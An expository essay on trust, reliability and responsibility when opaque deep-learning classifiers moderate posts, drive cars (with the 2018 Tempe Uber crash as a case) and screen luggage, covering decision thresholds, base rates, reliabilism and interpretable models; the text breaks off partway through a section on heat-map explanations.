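# Trust and responsibility when opaque classifiers moderate content, drive cars and screen luggage

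## The three jobs, and how a classifier does them

A classifier is a computer program that assigns items to categories. For example, an email filter separates spam from ordinary mail. Engineers now build most classifiers for images and text with deep learning. They feed labelled examples to a large network of numerical operations, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes the rules the network uses to sort items, and engineers can't simply read them off the trained network.

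Companies and public authorities use opaque classifiers to take down social media posts, steer driverless cars and search luggage at airports. The classifiers often do these jobs well, but they also fail, sometimes in ways their makers did not foresee and cannot fully explain. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much of each job to hand over and who should answer for the mistakes. Some would rely on any system with a good enough record. Others want reasons that people can check before a system's decision takes effect, or care most about keeping a person in control.

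When someone posts an angry comment about an ethnic group, a classifier scores it for hate speech. The classifier may now be a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The post then stays up, comes down or goes to a human reviewer, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. When a car's sensors pick up a shape near the kerb, a classifier labels it a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle. At an airport, software might mark a dense block beside some wiring in a scanner's image of a suitcase, and an officer then has to decide whether to open the case.

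### The classifier inside a car

With the post and the suitcase, the label leads almost directly to the action. A car needs more than a label, because an object's category doesn't determine how hard to brake. The label goes into a larger system that also predicts where things will move and plans a path around them.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how much the parts depend on each other. A test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed second by second what the software had done.

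According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software first labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then gave the object a goal based on that label (a vehicle in a lane would normally continue along it) and used the goal and the object's past positions to generate likely paths. If one of those paths crossed the car's own, the car changed its plan. The software also followed two rules that turned out to be very important. It stopped using an object's past positions whenever the label changed, and it treated anything labelled "other" as standing still.

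Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a "vehicle". Over the next few seconds the label switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other", then became "bicycle". Each time it changed, the software discarded the history of her movement across the road, so it predicted that she would stay put or travel along the neighbouring lane. It placed her squarely in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. Uber's engineers had also added a one-second pause before emergency braking, because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the pause ended, the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, but it hit her at 39 mph.

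The classifier never labelled her a pedestrian, and its label for her kept changing. These changes would have done less damage if the software had not discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. Uber changed that rule after the crash.

Newer cars still divide the labour, though less sharply, so "a classifier drives the car" is shorthand. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data. It outputs recognisable objects and "embeddings", strings of numbers that later components can use but people cannot read. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car, and a separate layer on board checks those paths. A slower model that handles both images and language helps with odd scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. Waymo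 (2026) still describes this split between fast and slow processing. This is the company's account of its own product, and it includes no figure for how often the checking layer stops a bad path.

### From examples to a score, and from a score to an action

Training a hate speech classifier starts with reviewers, who mark each post in a large collection as breaking the rule or not. The network, whose settings are arbitrary at first, produces a number for each post. The training procedure compares that number with the reviewers' label and shifts every setting slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes, the engineers test the network on labelled posts they kept back. The network learns to reproduce the reviewers' labels, including their mistakes. If the reviewers misread sarcasm in some dialect, the network will probably misclassify it too.

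The final step usually turns the network's outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. These scores look like probabilities, but they may not match how often posts actually break the rule. They are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the posts that score 0.8 break the rule. Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) point out in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* that poorly calibrated networks produce overconfident or underconfident scores.

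A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Raising the threshold makes the system flag fewer harmless cases (false alarms) but let more harmful ones through (misses). In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would raise its threshold, promising to require "much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). According to FIRE, a US free-speech advocacy group, Meta also raised the confidence it requires before it reduces the reach of a post. So a system can compare a single score with several thresholds, perhaps a low one for showing a post to fewer people and a higher one for deleting it. By changing a threshold, a company can change what happens to a huge number of posts without retraining the classifier.

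### Where to put the threshold

The textbook answer comes from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: choose whichever action has the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, c_FA the cost of a false alarm and c_M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the system flags the case, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FA. If it lets the case through, the expected cost is p × c_M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

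(1 − p) × c_FA < p × c_M

Adding p × c_FA to both sides gives c_FA < p × (c_FA + c_M), and therefore

p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which standard learning methods use by default. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.01, and it makes sense to open a suitcase that is 98% likely to be harmless. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, use a similar example, comparing a missed bomb on a flight with the search of an innocent passenger. A platform that thinks a wrongful deletion is four times as bad as leaving a nasty post up should set its threshold at 0.8.

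The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, but that ratio is easy to convert incorrectly. A comment in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, gives a threshold of 1/5 when a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. Elkan's formula gives 1/6, because odds of 1 to 5 correspond to a probability of 1/6.

The rule requires p to be a real probability, which an uncalibrated score is not. For such scores, Ling and Sheng describe trying many thresholds on labelled cases and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. This works as long as the classifier ranks cases in roughly the right order.

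The costs are harder to set. Ling and Sheng note that research in this field usually takes them as given, but a moderator has no given figure for the cost of deleting a political post in the week of an election. A false alarm harms the person whose post is deleted, while a miss harms the target of the abuse, and the formula adds the two costs together as if the same person bore both. Someone has to decide how to weigh them, and leaving the threshold at 0.5 treats the two errors as equally costly. Uber's one-second pause involved the same kind of judgement, even if no engineer wrote it down as a ratio.

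### Rare harms and false alarms

How often a flag is right depends heavily on prevalence, the share of cases that are harmful. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 cases are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 950 harmful cases and misses 50, but it also flags 9,990 harmless ones. Of its 10,940 flags, 950 are right, or under 9%.

The classifier is working properly, but how often its flags are right depends on how common harmful cases are. If one case in ten is harmful, about 91% of its flags will be right. If only one in a million is harmful, which may be closer to the situation with bombs in luggage, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real threat in the stream.

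Overall accuracy is a poor guide. In the same example, a program that never flags anything would get 99.9% of cases right, compared with the classifier's 99.0%, but would catch nobody. Ling and Sheng observe that ordinary training, which aims at accuracy, tends to produce such a program when harmful cases are rare. Under the cost rule, the classifier is better than flagging nothing only if a miss is more than about ten and a half times as bad as a false alarm, because it prevents 950 misses but raises 9,990 false alarms.

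Prevalence also affects the score. Engineers often train a network on a much higher proportion of harmful cases than occurs in use, so that it has enough of them to learn from, and this makes its scores too high. Elkan proved how to correct for this, which is simplest to do in odds. Suppose half the training cases were harmful and a new case scores 0.9, which is odds of nine to one. If only one case in 1,000 is harmful in use, the prior odds are one to 999 instead of even, so the corrected odds are nine to 999, a probability of harm of about 0.9%.

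Elkan's proof assumes that harmful and harmless cases each look the same in use as they did in training, and that only their proportions have changed. This assumption is fair for some medical tests but doubtful for content moderation and luggage screening, because abusive posters and smugglers have strong reasons to change what harmful cases look like.

### Why people cannot follow the model

A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it got from its input to its output. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), identified three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or a government keeps the model to itself to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, since most people could not read the code if they had it. The third is the model's scale and complexity, which prevent even the engineers who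 built it from following how it reaches its output.

A court order or an audit can overcome secrecy, and an expert witness can help with lack of expertise, but none of these helps much with scale. A network that Sikar and colleagues trained only to recognise handwritten digits has 206,922 adjustable numbers, and their network for sorting small photographs into ten categories has 86.4 million. An engineer can print out all of these numbers and still be unable to explain why the network classified a particular cat as a dog.

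In the Tempe investigation, openness revealed a lot about the system but did not solve that last problem. Uber gave the NTSB its data, and the NTSB had the expertise to analyze it. The NTSB could state what label the system gave at each moment, and it traced the failure to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. But its timeline does not link each flip between "vehicle" and "other" to anything in the lidar data. Not all of the failure came from opacity, though, because the rules that discarded past positions and delayed braking were ordinary design choices that a competent engineer could have read and questioned before the crash.

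### Trust, reliance and responsibility

Philosophers tend to use the word "trust" more strictly than people do when they talk of trusting a car or an algorithm. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the literature and describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different authors identify with goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Relying on something means expecting it to keep performing. We rely on a car to start on a cold morning, and if it doesn't, we are disappointed but don't expect an apology from it. When we trust a doctor to act in our interest and find out that she didn't care, we feel betrayed and think she owes us an explanation.

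Some of the philosophers in the survey think an AI system can still be a proper object of trust, for instance because users hold normative expectations of it that its designers have to meet. Others think that apparent trust in the system is really trust in its designers. For these three jobs, "reliance" seems the safer word. A passenger can rely on a driverless car and separately trust, or distrust, the company that runs it. Both reliance and trust can be mistaken. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who worked as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification and whose patients very likely trusted her.

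"Responsible" can also refer to either a task or the duties around it. An engineer who says that the perception software is responsible for spotting cyclists means that this is its job. Answerability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to the people it affects. The Oversight Board (2024) argues for this when it says that people deserve to know why their post was removed and whether a human or a machine made the decision. It adds that people who appeal should be able to give context, for example that the post was satire. Liability is a legal duty to pay, or to accept a penalty, for harm.

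These fell to different parties in Tempe. The software's task was to drive. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had chosen a design that gave her no alert when the one-second pause began. Uber delegated the driving to software but kept the duty to explain that design, because software cannot owe anyone an explanation. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a learning system causes harm for which no person can fairly be blamed. Tempe doesn't look like a clear example, because many identifiable people made identifiable choices.

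### How much to hand over

Delegation here means giving a system a task and some power to decide. It comes in degrees, and distinguishing four of them is enough for most purposes.

- Advise: the classifier offers an opinion and a person decides every case, as when software marks part of a bag's image and an officer looks at all of it anyway.
- Sort for review: the classifier chooses which cases a person sees, and in what order.
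- Decide subject to appeal: the classifier acts, and a person looks at the case only if someone objects.
- Decide alone: the classifier acts, and nobody can step in before the effects arrive.

One company may use classifiers for several of these jobs at once. Meta ranks posts so that reviewers see the potentially most harmful first. When its technology can judge a post, it acts or declines to act automatically. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that people keep the most nuanced and high-stakes decisions. Sorting also involves a good deal of deciding, because it determines what reviewers see. In the example with 1,000,000 cases, no reviewer sees the 50 misses unless somebody reports them.

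Sikar and colleagues tested one way to choose which cases go to a person. For each category, they averaged the network's outputs over the examples it got right, then measured how far each new output lay from that average. The cut-off is the distance from the average to the closest wrong answer, and anything at or beyond it goes to a person. The rule is cautious, so some correct answers also go to review. They tested it only on handwritten digits and small photographs, and a cut-off based on known errors cannot guarantee that new kinds of error will fall at or beyond it.

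Which degree makes sense depends on the job, and the three jobs differ more than the shared technology suggests.

| | Post scored for hate | Object on the road | Scanned bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds to days | Milliseconds to a few seconds | Seconds to minutes |
| Can anyone undo an error? | Partly: a post can return, but late, and readers cannot unsee abuse | Often not | A needless search, mostly yes; a missed bomb, no |
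| Prevalence of real harm | Low, and different for each rule and language | Hazards are routine, strange ones rare | Extremely low for bombs, higher for banned items |
| Adversaries | Many, and they adapt quickly | Few | Few, but determined |
| Who is harmed | Author (false alarm); targets of abuse (miss) | Passengers, pedestrians, other drivers | Searched passenger (false alarm); everyone on board (miss) |

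Available time limits the options most. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. The car then decides alone, regardless of any supervision rules in its operating manual. A bag can wait on the belt while an officer takes a second look, so sorting bags for review is practical as long as false alarms don't overwhelm the officers. A platform could choose any of the four degrees for a post, and a different one for spam than for political speech.

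## The case for relying on a proven record

Many engineers, and a good number of philosophers, would decide how much to delegate by looking at results. If a system has proved reliable at a job, they would let people rely on it for that job, even though nobody can follow how it reaches its outputs. No single author defends every step of this case. Put together from its best parts, it goes like this:

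1. A person is justified in believing an opaque system's output if a reliable process produced it.
2. Tests and other outside evidence can show that a process is reliable, without anyone following its inner workings.
3. If a system is reliable enough for what is at stake, and does less harm than whoever does the job now, it should get the job.
4. While people wait for a better or more intelligible system, the existing harm goes on.

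Once a system has proved less harmful than the alternative, people should start using it without waiting for an explanation of how it works.

### Belief without inspection

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) is about computer simulations, such as epidemic forecasts, which run through more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could never justifiably believe a simulation. Durán and Formanek's solution, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck, and people can tell the two machines apart without opening them.

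Goldman did not require the believer to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek do want reasons for thinking it is. An airport officer needn't trace the software's calculation, but somebody must be able to explain why the software counts as reliable and why the tests behind that claim are any good. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. People who prefer explanations face a similar problem. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that a program built to explain an opaque classifier is itself opaque. A doctor who looks at its heatmap still needs reasons to think the heatmap matches what the classifier did.

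In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) calls an algorithm reliable if it tends to give true outputs most of the time, and he says this tendency is "not merely a matter of track record". For example, if nobody has ever packed a bomb at an airport, its screening system has never missed one, but that record doesn't show whether the system would detect one.

A classifier that is right most of the time is not reliable enough for some jobs. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the required reliability should rise with the stakes. In a well-known example they borrow, a woman remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays. She can skip Friday's queue if a late deposit would mean a small fine, but she ought to check the opening hours first if it would ruin her. By the same reasoning, an error rate of one in twenty could be acceptable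 in a classifier that only sorts posts for review, but not in one that detects pedestrians for a car.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out that an error rate counts every mistake equally. If a face-matching program picks out the right suspect thousands of times and then places an innocent man at a murder scene, its error rate barely changes. Yet Humphreys thought one such mistake could be enough to stop calling the program reliable.

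Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that investigators should look for the piece of evidence that was inadequate, incorrect or missing when people judged the system reliable. His example is NarxCare, a program that flagged a patient as a drug user who was shopping around for prescriptions. Her pets' medicines were listed under her name, and nobody assessing the program had considered that possibility. If an error might be a random glitch, he suggests running the system again under similar conditions. An error that recurs is probably systematic.

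The rerun is less useful for a trained classifier, which will usually give the same output for the same image every time, so nearly all its serious errors will count as systematic. The search for missing evidence also seems too easy, because after any disaster somebody can name a check that should have been made. Durán's advice is useful to investigators, but it does less to show that people were right to rely on the system before the disaster.

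### What counts as proof

Durán and Formanek originally listed four kinds of evidence. One is verification and validation, which check that a program computes what its designers intended and that its results match the world. Another is robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree. The other two are a history of successes and failures with similar methods, and expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own. They illustrate robustness with two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy, which agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak but differed by 5–10% in the share of people infected. The agreement is some reason to think the date of the peak doesn't come from a quirk in either model.

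Durán later extended the theory to machine learning and sorted the evidence, which he calls reliability indicators, into three types:

- Technical performance: accuracy and error rates, tests on unfamiliar data, the handling of the data, and the past success of the methods.
- Scientific practice: how well the system's categories and assumptions fit established knowledge, and whether people who know the subject helped to build it.
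- Social scrutiny: replication, trials and open debate, through which a wider community accepts or rejects the system.

Durán insists that good performance is not enough. In his main example, an ugly one, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which is the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other. Durán mistakenly treats this score as being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had not simply memorised the photographs.

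Durán still calls the network unreliable. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the network connects a face to any of them. The network's record covers only one set of photographs, and Durán doubts that its accuracy would hold on a larger and more varied set. If the network did sort new faces correctly, a reliabilist could still argue that its lack of a theory didn't matter. But the labels separated people whom the authorities wanted or had convicted from people with no convictions, so the score doesn't account for undetected criminals or wrongful convictions. Similarly, a hate speech classifier's score doesn't account for mistakes in its reviewers' labels.

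The premise that outside evidence can establish reliability still holds, as long as "evidence" means more than a score. But the theory doesn't explain how to combine the evidence. Durán says that indicators come in degrees and can conflict, but he doesn't say how to weigh them, so two honest assessors could read the same file on a luggage scanner and disagree about whether to approve it.

### Aspirin, lithium and scanners

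The philosopher Alex John London compared opaque systems with medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still give lithium for bipolar disorder without knowing quite why it works. They have good reason to prescribe both, because the effects are well established. London concluded that people who reject an accurate system only because nobody can explain it are asking for an explanation that medicine often can't provide either.

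Explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because they believed irregular heartbeats led to sudden death. The reasoning was sensible and easy to follow, but the harm became clear only when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

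This is a strong argument for testing, but classifiers differ from aspirin in important ways. Aspirin stays the same, but a company can retrain its classifier overnight, and a trial of the old version may then be poor evidence about the new one. People also learn to evade content moderation, much as bacteria adapt to an antibiotic, so a classifier's good record can become out of date. And patients usually agree to take a drug, whereas pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk from a self-driving car. London himself wanted regulators to limit these systems to the specific tasks on which tests had shown them to be accurate.

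Durán and Jongsma add that doctors already use MRI scanners they can't fully explain, and are still responsible for mistakes made with them. But they argue that a reliable output isn't enough to decide what to do. Suppose an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are trying to keep the baby safe, and the algorithm's output doesn't show which choice is better. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to stay involved in the decision.

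Reliability alone doesn't settle whether a classifier should get the job, because someone must still weigh one kind of mistake against the other, as when choosing a threshold. A doctor can do this at the bedside, but the designers of a driverless car have to do it months before the emergency.

### The cost of waiting

Quantitative research supports the premise about delay. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the US research organisation RAND compared three policies, which would allow automated cars on sale once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The researchers modelled 500 scenarios, varying how quickly the cars arrive, spread and improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

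Introducing autonomous vehicles early rather than waiting could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Waiting did not lead to fewer long-term deaths in any of the conditions studied. At best the totals were comparable, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

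Rough arithmetic shows where such large numbers come from. About 35,000 people died on US roads in 2015, a figure quoted in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. If cars that are 10% safer did a tenth of all driving, they would prevent about 350 of those deaths a year. If cars that are 90% safer did all of it, they would prevent about 31,500. Reaching that point ten years sooner would save about 315,000 lives. The 10% improvement accounts for very little of the benefit, nearly all of which depends on whether selling imperfect cars early makes good cars common sooner.

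Selling self-driving cars early may well speed up their improvement, since companies learn from miles on real roads. But companies also learn from simulation and supervised test driving, and an early disaster can slow everyone down. Uber suspended its road tests after the Tempe crash. If early sales did not speed up improvement or adoption at all, most of the calculated benefit would disappear.

Average crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so a self-driving car that is 10% safer than average might still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. The number of lives it saves depends partly on whose driving it replaces.

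These results came from a model in 2017, and RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), a tool for building such scenarios, warns that the forces involved are "deeply uncertain". Waymo's driverless cars have since built up a crash record, so the argument no longer has to assume a safety level. The argument is also specific to roads, where the existing system kills tens of thousands of people a year. Bombs in luggage are so rare that a year's delay in buying new screening software might lead to no deaths, which would leave much less reason to hurry.

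### Reliable under which conditions?

A system has no single error rate. It has one rate for dry roads and another for snow, and the overall figure depends on the mix. Suppose human drivers and a piece of software have these crash rates per million trips:

| | Share of trips | Human drivers | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 2.5 | 1 |
| Night | 5% | 12.5 | 20 |
| All trips | 100% | 3.0 | 1.95 |

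The software is safer overall and more dangerous at night. A company could advertise the overall figure in the bottom row while a critic quoted the night figure above it, and both would be telling the truth. Somebody has to choose which class of conditions counts, because the record doesn't settle it. Narrower classes are more informative but contain fewer cases, and there may be no record at all for a woman pushing a bicycle across this road on a dark night. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing a class the generality problem.

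The reliabilist's best reply is to publish the separate rates and limit use to match them. In this example, if the software drives by day and people drive at night, the overall rate falls to about 1.6, lower than either could achieve alone. Engineers already define an operating domain for an automated vehicle, which sets out the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to drive. Such limits matter in medicine too. Durán discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States (though IBM's claims were reportedly inflated), but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. He concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

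This reply works only for conditions that somebody has thought of. Durán imagines a face detection program that works well until a pandemic puts everyone in masks. A careful team could have listed masks as a condition to test, but in 2018 it probably wouldn't have. Similarly, no number of successful encounters at crosswalks would have revealed the gap in Uber's design that led to the Tempe crash.

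Schmidt and Blatt propose extending computational reliabilism to cover the person using the system, because the belief comes from the software and its user together. They describe a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful, so the same output can be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. The robot also draws a radiation map designed for solid sources, and a police officer in a contaminated laboratory needs to know that radiation may come from sources that aren't solid.

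Under this proposal, an airport should test officers and software together, with the training and time the officers will have on the job. The proposal adds less for driverless cars, because no person forms a belief before the car brakes. Schmidt and Blatt accept that it can make sense to assess a fully automated machine on its own.

### Fewer harms, but to different people

If human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and software would kill 35 occupants and 30 pedestrians, switching to software would reduce total deaths from 100 to 65. But ten more pedestrians would die each year, and pedestrians gain nothing from a safer ride inside the car. The switch still counts as a clear improvement under the premise that a less harmful system should get the job.

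The objection has limits, because almost any safety measure changes who gets hurt. If no change could ever leave anyone worse off, a city could not move a bus stop. The objection is stronger when people can identify the losing group in advance and that group had no say. The same problem can arise in content moderation, where a classifier might make fewer mistakes overall than human reviewers but make most of them on posts in one dialect.

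A reliabilist can respond by keeping a separate record for each group. Schmidt and Blatt say that error rates for particular social groups matter, as well as the general rate. The city could then require that the software be no worse for pedestrians than human drivers. It might achieve this by keeping the cars on motorways or lowering their speed in town.

If neither works and the city waits, the delay will result in a net 35 additional deaths a year. Someone who counts only total deaths will find that indefensible, but someone who thinks pedestrians have a claim not to be put at greater risk for other people's benefit may accept it. With a more detailed record, both would know exactly what the choice involves, but they could still disagree about what to do even if they agreed on every number.

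### Trusting whoever did the testing

Most people can't test a driverless car or a baggage scanner, so relying on one means trusting whoever tested it, which is often the company selling it.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, defends relying on opaque systems that have proved reliable, using the example of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the structure of proteins. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen had argued that scientists cope with methods they don't understand by trusting colleagues who do, and that with a deep network there may be no such colleague. Ortmann answers that nobody needs to understand the network in that way, as long as there is convincing evidence that it is reliable in a given context, from researchers who can be trusted to have tested it properly. AlphaFold2 was tested unusually well, in a competition whose organisers hold back the correct structures until the teams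 have sent in their predictions. A company that picks its own test cases and publishes its own results gives outsiders much weaker evidence of reliability.

Schmidt and Blatt would give the task to certifiers, independent institutions that assess systems against recognised standards while other experts oversee them. A police officer can't judge the work of the hundreds of developers behind a rescue robot, but she can rely on a certificate, much as patients rely on a drug regulator. Certifiers could also test systems with real users, in something like clinical trials. Schmidt and Blatt think trusting certifiers is reasonable mostly in liberal democracies, where people are free to expose a certifier's misconduct. Even there, airport security is a harder case, because publishing a list of the bombs a scanner misses would help attackers.

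The certifiers would need more than test results. Schmidt and Blatt want developers to give them a "construction model", which lists the main parts of the system, how they interact, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Without it, a tester has little idea which errors to look for. Uber's rule of discarding past positions, for instance, could have gone unnoticed through a long run of uneventful drives. Schmidt and Blatt accept that computational reliabilism therefore can't avoid the demand for transparency altogether.

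## The case for requiring reasons that people can check

Many critics think accuracy isn't enough when a classifier's decision restricts someone, for instance by removing their post or searching their belongings. They want reasons that somebody can check. The person affected needs reasons to contest the decision. If a platform deletes a woman's post and tells her only that its classifier is right 97% of the time, she doesn't know which rule she broke or which words broke it, so she has nothing to argue with. Whoever oversees the system also needs reasons, to find errors that don't show up in test scores.

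Contesting a decision and finding errors take different kinds of reason. If the company says that the woman used a slur against a religious group, she can answer that she was quoting an insult in order to condemn it. Her answer works even if the slur had no effect on the classifier's score, because she is disputing whether the deletion was justified. An overseer looking for errors needs to know what produced the score. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a network for reading x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some images. The word showed which type of machine took the picture and nothing about the patient's lungs. A network like that could do well on test images from the same hospitals and badly at a hospital with different equipment.

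Koskinen's *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023) supports the part of this case that concerns overseers. She argues that scientists rely on a deep network blindly if no colleague understands it well enough to take responsibility for it. Durán, by contrast, would accept outside evidence of the network's reliability.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks engineers should build models that people can follow, at least for high-stakes decisions. She objects to the usual practice of building an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it.

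Her main example comes from US courts, some of which use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a model that a learning algorithm called CORELS produced from Florida data:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
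- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

That is the whole model, and its error rates on the Florida data were similar to those of COMPAS. A 22-year-old with two offences on his record can see why it predicts an arrest. If one of those offences belongs to another man with the same name, he can also show that correcting the record would reverse the prediction. A readable rule can still be unfair, and he might also object to this one's use of age and sex.

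With COMPAS, he might never find the mistake. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. For a form with 130 independent entries, the chance is about 73%. Judges also may not know that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. But COMPAS is a better argument against trade secrets than against deep learning. Rudin herself says that experts designed it by hand and that people could probably follow it if the company published it.

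Rudin has two main complaints about explanations fitted to a model afterwards. The first is that they can't be completely accurate, because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and nobody looking at a single case knows which group it is in. She concludes that people can't trust the original model either. That goes too far, because a bad explanation of a pedestrian detector doesn't change the detector's test results.

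Her more serious complaint is that a second model, built to explain the first, can make the same predictions from different information. Suppose an opaque model uses age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanatory model could reproduce most of its predictions using race, and a defendant would then be told that the court's software had rated him a higher risk because he was black, even though race was never an input. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS. The opposite mistake seems just as possible, where the explanation cites only acceptable factors but the original model does use race.

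### From tables to pictures and posts

Rudin calls it a myth that people must give up accuracy to get a model they can read. Her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful facts, such as a borrower's debts or a defendant's age. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, models that people could read did as well as opaque ones with explanations attached. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading the models, noticing faults in the data and correcting them.

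She also gives a reason to expect this elsewhere. Limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. This is plausible for a table with a dozen columns but less so for a photograph, which is a grid of brightness values, because no short rule about individual pixels will pick out a cyclist.

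For images, Rudin therefore describes a different kind of readable model. Her colleagues gave a deep network an extra layer that stores small pieces of training photographs as prototypes, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow. The network compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to reach its answer, so a person who sees that the bird's throat matched a stored throat is seeing a step in the calculation. These networks were about as accurate as the originals without the extra layer.

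But the network also learns what counts as similar, and nobody can read that part. A scanner might match a corner of a suitcase to a stored image of a detonator, but an officer wouldn't know whether the match came from the shape, the density or a smudge in both images. The prototypes make the model easier to question, but it is still harder to read than four lines about age and prior offences.

Posts are even harder to classify with readable rules. A list of banned words is easy to read but often wrong, because the same slur can be an attack or, among members of the group it targets, a sign of affection. Telling the two apart depends on who is speaking, to whom, and in what tone, and that information doesn't come as structured data.

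Rudin suggests forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. That rule would probably remove COMPAS, but it would still allow an opaque pedestrian detector in a car until somebody built a readable one that was just as good. Even a strict version of her policy would therefore change less in moderation, driving and luggage screening than her title suggests. Her milder proposal would make companies report how accurate a readable alternative would be, which would at least force them to try building one.

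### How a heat map can mislead

The usual explanation for an image classifier is a heat map, a coloured layer over the picture that marks the areas that supposedly mattered. The simplest method uses calculus. If S is the network's score for "knife" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map's value at that pixel is

∂S/∂xᵢ

which is how fast the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. For a toy network with two pixels and the score S = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the values are 3 and 0.1, so the first pixel glows and the second hardly shows. In a deep network, the values hold only for very small changes to this particular image.

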